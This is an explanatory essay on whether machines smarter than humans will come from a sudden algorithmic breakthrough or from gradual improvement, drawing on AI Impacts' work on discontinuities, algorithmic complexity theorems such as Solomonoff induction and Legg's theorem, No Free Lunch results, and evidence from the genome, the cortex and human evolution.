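# Sudden Algorithmic Breakthroughs or Gradual Improvement as the Route to Machines Smarter than Humans

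## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Many people who work in artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to match humans at most intellectual work one day and then exceed them, but they disagree about the route. Some think the field is missing an idea. They expect somebody to find, perhaps by luck, a new way for machines to learn or reason that will let them do things no amount of effort with the old methods could achieve. Others think no such idea is needed, because better methods, more computation and more data each improve machines a little every year, and these gains will eventually add up to more than human ability.

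The disagreement matters for planning. If building a machine smarter than humans requires one missing idea, the machine might arrive next year or in a century, perhaps with no sign the year before that it was close. If gradual improvements are enough, people who follow the trends have a chance of predicting its arrival.

### Some basic terms

Most current AI systems get their abilities from training. *Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1978), a draft for an encyclopedia by John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term, describes an old example, Arthur Samuel's checkers program. A few numbers determined how the program judged a position, such as how much a king was worth against a single man. The program was trained on books of master games, by adjusting the numbers until they predicted as many as possible of the moves that the masters thought good. Language models, the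 systems behind today's chatbots, are trained in the same way on a vastly larger scale. A language model typically contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training tunes them until the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

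A better method can save compute, and McCarthy's draft has an example of that too. A chess master wrote a program that looked at the seven most plausible moves, seven replies to each, and so on four moves deep, which makes 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions. He had not noticed that the program could skip most of them. Once it finds one reply that makes a move worse than an earlier candidate, it can drop that move and ignore the other replies. With the moves in the best possible order, this shortcut reduces the 2,401 positions to 97, a factor of about 25. At eight moves deep, the factor is about 1,200.

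In this report, an algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that lets a machine do what earlier methods could not do, or could do only with far more resources. An incremental improvement is a small gain within an existing method, usually one of many that add up. Which of the two a method counts as can depend on scale. The chess shortcut, for example, is convenient in a shallow search but almost necessary for a deep one.

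Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means a machine much better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. A machine can exceed people in many respects for years and still be neither. Pocket calculators have long been better than anyone at arithmetic, yet McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that computers still lacked some abilities that two-year-olds have, though they had others that children develop only as teenagers.

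This unevenness probably persists up to the human level. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with self-driving cars. A car has to be safe in every circumstance before people let it drive alone, and by the time it can handle the hardest ones, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles. By the same logic, the first machine that equals people at everything will already be well ahead of them at some things.

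### From Good's explosion to McCarthy's Einsteins

An argument by the British statistician I. J. Good made the subject seem urgent. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

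Good's definition requires the machine to surpass people in everything, but a machine that was better than people only at designing machines could start the same process. The argument also doesn't cover how people would build the first one. Good's separate opinion was that the designers would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

McCarthy held a similar view for decades, and people usually remember it as a joke. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) quotes a version in which human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan ...", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) gives 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources, and Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of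 Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978. The exact figures don't matter here. In the joke, the science comes first and the big engineering money afterwards, and the insight required is that of nearly nine great physicists, much more than a single missing idea.

McCarthy's serious statements fit the joke fairly well. In a 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he was sure that machines would eventually do any intellectual task humans can do, and that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme that would achieve this by a given date. Five years later he thought human-level intelligence outside narrow domains would remain far off until a breakthrough came. In an interview for *Thinking About Thinking*, he told the journalist George Johnson (1984) that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein", but he thought it more likely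 that AI was a difficult science like genetics and might take just as long.

Twenty years later, he was no closer to a date. "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", McCarthy (2004) wrote in the slides for a talk. He also wrote that more of the same, such as computers a thousand times faster or bigger neural nets (networks of simple units whose connection strengths a computer adjusts in training), would not be enough. Language models are, among other things, much bigger neural nets, so later events have tested this opinion more than any of his others.

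In 2007 he also thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough for intelligence, if only people knew how to program them. If he was right, computers would be far faster than necessary by the time someone found the missing idea, and the first machine to use it might be very capable from the start.

Salamon and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, turned the contrast into a question one could investigate. They asked how "intelligible" intelligence is, meaning how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics. At the other extreme is the view, which they take from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that the mind is a Swiss army knife of special-purpose solutions. They argued that the more intelligible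 intelligence is, the more we should expect a conceptual breakthrough, little warning, and a sudden rise past the human level. But each of these outcomes can occur without the others, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from assuming that they occur together.

### Four questions that people run together

When somebody predicts "sudden" AI, the prediction may concern any of the following:

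- Does the decisive idea come suddenly, or do people approach it step by step?
- Does capability jump when the idea comes?
- Is progress fast afterwards?
- Does one group get far ahead of everyone else?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, an idea can come suddenly but take a long time to develop. Johnson notes that about a century passed between Gregor Mendel's plant experiments, which founded genetics, and Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA. In AI, people had been proposing since the 1940s a "child machine" that would improve by reading and by learning from experience. In 2007, McCarthy reported that programs still could not learn much of what a child learns from physical experience, and did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

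Capability might also jump without a new idea. A laboratory that spent a hundred times more on training than anyone before it could far exceed the trend with a method that every competitor knew. Whether there is a jump may depend on what one measures. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which can improve smoothly for generations until they are good enough to reach the next island, and then the number of inhabited islands jumps.

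Speed is also a separate question from continuity. A measure of capability that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, yet an observer could predict each month's value from the previous months. Good's explosion may well follow this pattern. AI Impacts points out that in a feedback loop where better AI speeds up AI research, each step is only a little faster than the last, so the process is not strictly a discontinuity, although people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference. Takeoff, the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones, can therefore be both fast and continuous.

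By the same arithmetic, a group could get far ahead without any jump. If one laboratory is three months ahead of another and capability doubles once a year, the leader's system is about 19 per cent more capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable. But a jump creates no lasting lead if the discoverer publishes the idea and rivals copy it within weeks. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks that a small group could take over the world "without a step change in anything", but that this is less likely than a takeover that begins with one (Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*).

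### Measuring a jump

Of the four, the question about jumps in capability has the clearest yardstick. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past, and gives its size in years: how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement? For a measure that rises by a steady amount each year, this comes to

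size in years = (new value − value the old trend predicts) ÷ yearly gain under the old trend.

The group's worked example is computer chess. A Swedish association called SSDF plays chess programs against each other and publishes their ratings. The best rating rose fairly steadily for years, then jumped in 2007 to a level that the old trend would have taken a little over five more years to reach. In an invented example, if the best rating normally rises 40 points a year and a new program appears 210 points above the expected rating, the discontinuity is 210 ÷ 40, or about five and a quarter years.

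The number of years a jump represents depends heavily on the choice of trend, which AI Impacts acknowledges is a matter of judgement. If recent gains had been 60 points a year and the analyst had extrapolated from those, the same 210 points would count as three and a half years of progress. The chart also does not show what caused the jump. Each entry on the Swedish list is a program running on a particular computer, so a jump can come from better code, a faster machine or both.

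A program that made five years' worth of progress at chess in one afternoon might still be no closer to AGI. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), early researchers may have been so optimistic partly because they believed that understanding the essence of great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Programs did reach grandmaster level, but by McCarthy's account they used a narrower set of mental mechanisms than human players do and compensated with huge amounts of calculation.

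Because a jump is measured against a field's usual rate of progress, the same improvement can be large in one field and trivial in another. An eightfold improvement over the trend equals three years of progress where the measure normally doubles every year, but only three months where it doubles every month. Large discontinuities therefore become harder to achieve as a field speeds up, even if the ideas are just as good. AI Impacts counts jumps of more than about ten years of progress as large and finds them rare across technologies. By that standard, the 2007 leap in chess was noticeable but not large.

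AI Impacts leaves out cases where the only jump is that something exists for the first time. When a factory finished the first Xootr scooter, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which by this measure is infinitely many years of progress. The first AGI will produce the same meaningless infinity in the number of AGIs. Leaving out such cases might hide something important, because a new kind of machine could start at a high level on a measure nobody had thought to keep. AI Impacts answers that anything important enough to transform the economy would also show up in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This seems right in most cases, provided somebody has kept the broader measure and looks at it.

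We could tell whether progress became fast by comparing growth rates before and after an advance, and whether anyone was far ahead by measuring the gap between the first and second groups in both months and capability. It is hardest to check in advance whether a decisive idea exists and could come suddenly. For that, we can only reason from how complex a general learner has to be, how evolution produced one, and how people arrived at their other inventions.

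### The main positions

Some researchers expect one compact theory of intelligence to bring human-level machines with little warning, and Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence in 2010 weakly favoured something similar. McCarthy expected several fundamental ideas and would not predict when they would arrive. Others suspect that today's method, training large neural networks, already contains the essential idea and that only more hardware and adjustment are needed. People who hold the Swiss army knife view expect techniques to accumulate slowly, one domain after another. Still others expect very fast progress without a jump, with AI changing the world a great deal before it reaches the human level. AI Impacts sees no convincing reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely near AGI than in technology generally, where such discontinuities are rare, though it regards the question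 as open. Grace found none of the arguments for a jump especially compelling, but she thought she was probably missing something because so many thoughtful people disagreed with her.

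## What mathematics says about how complex a general learner must be

Whether one idea could be enough to build a general intelligence depends partly on how much there is to discover. One person could think of a method that fits on a page, but not of ten thousand separate tricks at once. Mathematicians can define the length of the shortest program that can do a given job, and they have proved several theorems about programs that learn.

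### The intelligibility argument

Salamon and colleagues' forecast of a breakthrough with little warning depends on how complex a general learner must be. If a few principles are enough, the decisive step is working them out, and neither faster hardware nor a longer list of techniques can replace it. There would be little warning because a theory can be nearly useless until its last piece is in place. Neuroscientists would probably discover the principles that make the brain work, and engineers would use them, before anyone could copy a whole brain in detail. People might also understand the finished design well enough to show that it was safe.

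Cosmides and Tooby's Swiss army knife view, in which intelligence consists of many special-purpose solutions, leads to the opposite forecast. AI builders would often have to find techniques by luck, and nobody would fully understand the result. Salamon and colleagues compare the problem to completing a telephone book, since no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan directory will produce the thousands of numbers in the second half.

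The history of genetics suggests that a short theory can develop gradually. But if the shortest workable program for general intelligence were enormous, a single decisive idea would be close to impossible, so it matters whether mathematics rules out a short program.

### Measuring complexity

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints a given string of zeros and ones and then stops. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, compare 0101010101 with 1001011100. A program can produce the first by printing "01" five times. The second has no obvious pattern, so the shortest program probably just quotes it. The difference in program length hardly matters at ten digits but is huge at a million. A program that prints "01" half a million times is barely longer than one that prints it five times, while a record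 of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits.

Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Most strings have no short description. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, according to a bound used in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023).

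Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A three-line program that needs a billion years to finish counts as simple.

### An ideal predictor and an ideal problem solver

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used this idea to define a predictor that works on any kind of data. Take every possible program and give each a starting weight of

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits),

so that a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. Then look at the data so far, discard every program whose output disagrees with it, and let the remaining programs vote on the next symbol according to their weights. After 01010101, the short program that repeats "01" outweighs the longer ones that print the same eight digits and then do something else.

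The method, known as Solomonoff induction, has a guaranteed limit on how much worse it can do than a rival program. A predictor's loss is one bit if it gave the actual next symbol a probability of one half, two bits if it gave a quarter, and so on. If the rival is a program of 1,000 bits, Solomonoff induction's total loss will exceed the rival's by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the data go on. It therefore eventually predicts about as well as any method a computer can run.

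No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Doing so would require knowing which programs will ever print another symbol and which will calculate forever, and Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out in every case. But one can write down a procedure that would reach the same predictions with unlimited computing power. Salamon and colleagues note that general-purpose learners of this kind fit easily into 100 lines of Python.

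Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, did something similar for problem solving. His procedure takes an exact specification of a problem and runs three processes side by side. The first, with a tenth of the computer's time, goes through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit. The second, with another tenth, works out what those time limits come to for the input at hand. The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run whichever program currently has the best limit. For any program p that provably solves the problem, the total time is at most

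5 × (p's proven time limit) + d × (time to calculate that limit) + c,

where c and d depend on p but not on the input. So on large enough inputs, and provided the limits are quick to calculate, the procedure is at most about five times slower than the best program anyone could prove correct, even if nobody has ever thought of that program.

The problem is the size of the constant c, which covers the search through the proofs and doubles with each extra bit of proof length. If the shortest proof were only 1,000 bits long, about 125 typed characters, c would exceed 10^300 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and adds that the theorem is no help with poorly specified problems, which surely include most of the problems people use their intelligence to solve.

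He also proved that a program can be among the shortest for a task and, apart from these constants, among the fastest. The short program in the proof is the search procedure itself, which is short because it leaves all discovery until it runs. The proof is therefore weaker support than it may seem for a simple core of intelligence, a compact learning method that accounts for most of what general intelligence can do.

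The two results show that generality alone does not require a long program. Salamon and colleagues point out that they leave open whether any equally general method can run on real hardware, and whether such a method would be simple. The same gap between theory and practice once existed for computers. Turing's theory showed that one simple machine can carry out any calculation, but such machines could have turned out to be always hopelessly slow compared with special-purpose ones. In fact, fairly simple general-purpose designs work well for a great many tasks. Salamon and colleagues count this as some evidence for intelligibility, but it was an engineering discovery that nobody could have derived from the theory.

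### Legg's theorem

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. The computer scientist Shane Legg proved that a slightly weaker predictor that can run cannot be just as elegant, at least if it has to handle every sequence up to a given complexity (Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*).

In his set-up, a predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It has learned a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. It may use unlimited time, memory and data, but for every predictor there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong. One can generate this sequence by running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of its guess as the next digit. The program that does this is the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

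A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would be among those it is supposed to learn. Legg also proved that a complexity of about n bits, plus a small term that grows with the logarithm of n, is enough.

Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one that matches the data. To avoid waiting forever for programs that have got stuck, it needs the count of those programs that go on producing output forever. This count takes about n bits to write down, and it makes up the necessary complexity, which is not a collection of techniques for seeing, talking and planning.

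It also matters only for very strange sequences. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn to predict, from some point onwards, every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. That includes any sequence a real computer could keep generating for long. The predictor works by trying all programs up to a certain length, and after 100 digits it needs up to about 10^60 steps to make one guess. It is therefore short and extremely general, but far too slow to use.

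The difficulty returns when running time is limited, because the sequence that defeats a fast predictor is itself fairly fast to compute. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) similarly argues that any predictor a computer can run will lose, on a sequence that contradicts it at every step, to a rival that takes about as long to run and confidently predicts the opposite, by a margin that grows without limit. This matters in practice only if the world contains such sequences, and it probably contains few apart from those that opponents produce on purpose.

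Legg's second theorem limits what anyone can prove about whether a predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity. In any consistent system of mathematics able to express such claims, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove one about any predictor. If somebody could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of this kind, then print the predictor that the proof was about. The program would then be a short description of that predictor, which is impossible because, by the first theorem, the predictor has no short description. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of system the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits.

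He concluded that beyond some point the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. This counts against one version of the breakthrough story, in which a theorist derives a master program and proves how powerful it is before anyone runs it. It hardly affects the other versions. Someone might still find a short program that learns most of what people can learn, and confirm that it works by running it. Engineers build language models without proof that the models can do the things they do.

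### No free lunch

A second group of theorems seems to rule out general learners altogether. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 18. An unknown rule turns each of these numbers into one of the same nineteen numbers. We learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would say 0, but about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers, about 15 quintillion for each. One that fits perfectly is

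x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19,

which turns 0 into 9. If all rules were equally likely, the observations would say nothing about 0.

The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this. Goldblum and colleagues discuss David Wolpert's version, in which a learner sorts new examples into two classes. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learner's accuracy on the new examples is exactly 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. A learner can beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others.

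The past success of simple rules isn't enough to justify a learner's preference for them, because guessing which kind of rule comes next from the kinds that came before is another learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to this problem, so every learner has to start with some preference that it did not get from data.

AI researchers still use the theorems to argue against general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely thought to be the best human chess player ever, plays poorly compared with ordinary chess software. The paper also argues that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost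 none left for each.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim that human intelligence is not general. They say the brain is general in Turing's sense, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

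This answer seems correct, but it is irrelevant to AGI as defined here. A machine that did nearly all the intellectual work people do would need to handle only the same small fraction of problems. The theorems count all possible problems equally, and almost all of those have no pattern, like the coin tosses.

Goldblum and colleagues reply to No Free Lunch by arguing that real data are highly compressible and that data from very different fields share some of their structure, so one learner with a preference for simple patterns can do well on many of them. To test this, they rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, into images and fed them to neural networks designed to recognise pictures. Although the tables contained nothing resembling a picture, the networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove a limit on their errors with new examples.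 The researchers also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, strongly favoured number sequences that short formulas can generate. Untrained language models with random connection strengths did too, so the preference for simplicity is at least partly there before any learning starts.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the findings but think the explanation is incomplete, because what counts as simple depends on the language of description, and appealing to past success raises the problem about experience again. This is a fair philosophical objection, but a forecast does not require justifying the world's regularities from nothing. It requires only that they exist and that one program can use them in many fields. As Salamon and colleagues put it, if there is a general intelligence useful for many tasks, there must be a "general intelligibility" in all of those tasks.

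The history of the field fits this. Goldblum and colleagues describe how specialised methods for text, images and other data gave way to a few kinds of neural network, and then largely to one, the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This counts against the strongest form of the Swiss army knife view, at least for learning methods. It gives little support to the idea that a breakthrough is missing, because people already have the learner that displaced the specialised methods.

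### The learning program and what it learns

People arguing about simplicity often confuse a learning program with the knowledge it acquires. A language model with ten billion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. The code that sets up and trains the network is tiny by comparison, and nearly all of the model's specific knowledge of chemistry or French came from the training text.

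AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is an even clearer case because it used no human games. Finzi and colleagues describe how it started from the rules of a game and a learning method and produced a large network that plays better than any human. By Kolmogorov's measure, that network contains almost no information, since a short program consisting of the rules and the learning method can regenerate it. Finzi and colleagues think this measure plainly misses something. They propose another, called epiplexity, which is roughly how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

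The distinction weakens one argument for the Swiss army knife view. Someone who examined AlphaZero's network without knowing its history would find a lot of detail about particular positions, and might conclude that somebody had built it trick by trick. An adult human mind might look just as complicated even if its learning method were simple. To judge how simple the method is, we have to look at what was there before learning began, which in people is limited by the size of the genome.

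Even if the laws of nature are simple, a practical mind may have to be complex. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine which squares of a grid turn on or off. Patterns emerge that move across the grid and collide in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, but one with limited power does better to learn the kinds of moving pattern and how each behaves, so it has to know more than the rules that produced the data. The less a mind can compute, the more of these shortcuts it needs, and a large collection of shortcuts is more or less what the Swiss army knife view describes. But a short learning program could acquire them by itself.

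A new method may also have to catch up with the knowledge that existing systems have already learned. Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to lose to a rival program by at most about the rival's length in bits. If the rival includes 20 gigabytes of learned numbers, this allows a loss of 160 billion bits. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by letting the short programs look things up. A program can then refer to *Hamlet* by its title instead of quoting the whole play, and it can refer to an existing trained network in the same way. They prove that any rival that still does much better must contain additional information about the data to be predicted. In practice, someone who discovered a better learning method today could start with the text, trained networks and computers that already exist. The time between the idea and a capable machine would depend on how much of the learning had to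 be done again.

### Efficiency at realistic compute

We can learn little from the theorems about how well a program can do with the compute that people have. The pessimistic ones mostly concern worst cases or averages over problems that nobody encounters. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, makes this point in response to a related argument, that AI must stay weak because many important problems become intractable as they grow. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is a standard example of such a problem. Yet programs have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and for 1,904,711 places around the world they have found a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length.

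The optimistic theorems have the same defect, since they either leave out how much computation is needed or absorb it into constants like Hutter's. Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between saving data and saving computing time. They do cite preliminary evidence that current AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. In one experiment, a neural network trained on the output of random programs learned to make approximately the predictions that Solomonoff's method would. If the resemblance holds for large language models, they may already use the simple core, and the remaining task is to reduce the computation it needs. But a rough approximation can be far from the ideal, and nobody has measured how far these systems are from it.

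Ebtekar and colleagues also ask how much of the transformer's design is historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. With unlimited computation to search for good predictors, they write, perhaps even Plato could have discovered it. Real researchers have limited computation, and no theorem establishes how much they need to find such designs. The best evidence that general intelligence is possible with realistic resources is the human brain, which learns a great deal in a few decades on modest energy.

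## What evolution and the human brain show

Evolution and learning together produced human intelligence. Evolution shaped nervous systems for more than half a billion years, and each child then learns to speak, reason and earn a living in about twenty years. We can't infer from the brain's existence how hard its design was to find, or whether evolution or learning contributed more to human intelligence.

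The more a child's abilities come from one general learning method, rather than from skills built in by evolution, the more likely it is that a single idea could lead to AGI.

### What evolution supplies

*A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), describes evolution and lifetime learning as nested loops. The outer loop, evolution, changes the genome from one generation to the next, with the number of offspring as the score. The inner loop, learning, changes the connections in one animal's brain. Zador thinks the outer loop accounts for most animal behaviour. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Each species of deer mouse digs its own style of burrow, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

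An animal that is 98 per cent competent at birth has an advantage over one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, because many animals die within that month. Learning is useful where the environment varies too much for genes to encode the right behaviour. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

People spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, yet much of what they learn fits into inherited structures. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces to other objects when they first see them. Both later learn to recognise particular individuals from the ones they meet.

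GPT-3 learned from 300 billion words and pieces of words, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. One explanation is that people have a much better learning method that AI researchers haven't found yet. Zador's explanation is that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning, while a child starts with what evolution extracted from quadrillions of earlier lives. If he is right, children learn quickly because of this head start, and training might give a machine a similar one.

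The head start cannot consist only of ready-made skills, because people learn algebra and programming, which evolution never selected for. Salamon and colleagues suggest that people put old abilities to new uses, for example by using mental pictures to think about abstract ideas. This would explain why people are very good at seeing and finding their way but struggle with long sums in their heads. It would also mean that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking, and that many different sets of specific abilities can add up to something fairly general.

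### How much fits through the genome

Most of what evolution supplies has to pass from parent to child in DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries 2 bits:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes.

This has to cover the whole body, including the liver and the immune system. Zador compares it with the wiring of the brain. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. A complete list would need

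10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A roundworm with 302 neurons could inherit a full wiring list, but a person can only inherit rules for growing a brain, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours", and has to leave the rest to development and experience.

The genome's 750-megabyte bound rules out a mind that evolution specified connection by connection. It is weaker evidence for a simple core of intelligence, because 750 megabytes could hold the text of more than a thousand novels. Ten thousand separate tricks of 10 kilobytes each would take up only 100 megabytes, so a mind made of many such tricks would fit too. Genome size is also a poor guide to what a genome builds, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours.

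An experiment with artificial networks suggests how much ability a small genome can encode. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to read handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 numbers, served as the genome and learned to predict the strength of each connection from labels on the two neurons it joined. It could generate a full network that read 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any training, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, the figure was 79 per cent. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

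A short description can therefore produce a great deal of competence. But in the photograph task, the compressed networks did not learn any faster; they started further along the same learning curve. When the researchers reused the digit network's inherited wiring for pictures of clothes, the network learned slightly more slowly than a blank one, although some of the photograph network's wiring did help with reading house numbers. The miniature genome had mostly captured knowledge of particular tasks rather than a better way of learning. We can't tell from the human genome's size alone whether the same is true of it.

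DNA isn't the only source of the information in a brain. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, and a growing brain also gets information from the womb, the senses and other people. These other sources greatly affect what an adult knows, but they probably make little difference to the estimate of what evolution built into the brain, because an egg cell is unlikely to contain anything like a wiring diagram.

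The more serious problem for forecasting is that a short program can be very hard to find. There are 2^80,000 possible programs of 10 kilobytes, far too many to try. The genome's size limits the length of a human brain's specification, but not the time people might need to discover an equivalent.

### Whether the cortex uses one learning method

Within this budget, evolution could have reused one learning method everywhere or produced a different one for each job. The best evidence of reuse comes from the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the brain that is central to perception and reasoning. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and Zador notes that the areas for vision and hearing have quite similar wiring. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets towards the region that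 normally processes sound. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could see with it.

The rewired animals had blurrier sight than normal ones, however, and the rewired region had a less orderly arrangement of cells than a normal visual cortex. Cortical areas also differ in their layers and connections, and some functions seem tied to particular areas. People who lose a region called the fusiform face area have permanent trouble recognizing faces, so other parts of the cortex apparently cannot take over easily, at least in adults. Most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex, in structures that also learn but have quite different wiring.

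The evidence fits a common plan with local variations better than it fits either extreme. This is encouraging for people who hope to find a compact learning method, but nobody has written the plan down as a program that learns as people do. A uniform cortex also would not prove that AI is missing an idea, because GPT-3 is a stack of 96 layers of nearly the same design and learned translation, arithmetic and much else through one training method.

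### From chimpanzees to humans

The best-known evolutionary argument for a sudden jump starts from three premises:

- Evolution had little time. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, roughly 1 per cent of the time for which nervous systems have existed.
- The genetic change was modest. Where the two genomes line up, they differ in only a little over 1 per cent of their letters, and most of these differences probably have no effect.
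- The gain in power was huge. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while humans have been to the Moon and largely decide whether chimpanzees survive.

A small change to an almost adequate brain produced an enormous gain, and a small change to an almost adequate AI system might do the same.

The premises are fairly safe, but the small change need not have been a new idea. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei, found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cortex. The total is roughly what one would expect in a primate with a brain that size, and the cortical count is two to three times a chimpanzee's. Salamon and colleagues cite studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, and take this as a sign that evolution could raise intelligence by making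 the same kind of brain bigger. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain works on any principle absent from a mouse's. If they are right, the step to humans resembled building a bigger computer of the same design, and an AI laboratory could repeat it without a breakthrough.

Scale may not account for the whole gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and people. Han and colleagues found in 2013 that mice with human glial cells, which support neurons, learned several tasks better than ordinary mice. The quality of a brain's cells can evidently matter too, though the test was on mice and the effect was far smaller than that gap.

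Zador thought in 2019 that AI was far from matching a mouse, but that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond that, because evolution added language and reason so late. Language models have since learned to write essays and solve mathematical problems before any robot could look after itself in a field as a mouse does. This supports his suspicion that abstract thought is not especially hard, but counts against the idea that a machine needs an animal's abilities first.

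Another explanation for the human leap is culture. People with brains like ours lived for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and a person cut off from other people's knowledge is not very powerful. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in 1861 partly because they did not know how to prepare a local plant properly, in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. Henrich thinks humans dominate the planet because they copy one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate. A slight improvement in copying can be enough for each generation of a species to learn more than it forgets, and the species' power can then grow for thousands of years with little further change in the brain.

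Culture was hard to start because early humans had no reason to share ideas if no one was listening, and no reason to listen if no one was sharing, as Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, writes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AI developers don't have this problem, because they can train a machine on everything people have written. They have already done so, so machines have had much of the benefit and cannot repeat the leap in the same way. Culture has also made both kinds of progress. Salamon and colleagues point to simple, general inventions such as the scientific method, and to the slow accumulation of specific ones such as potato farming and Arabic numerals.

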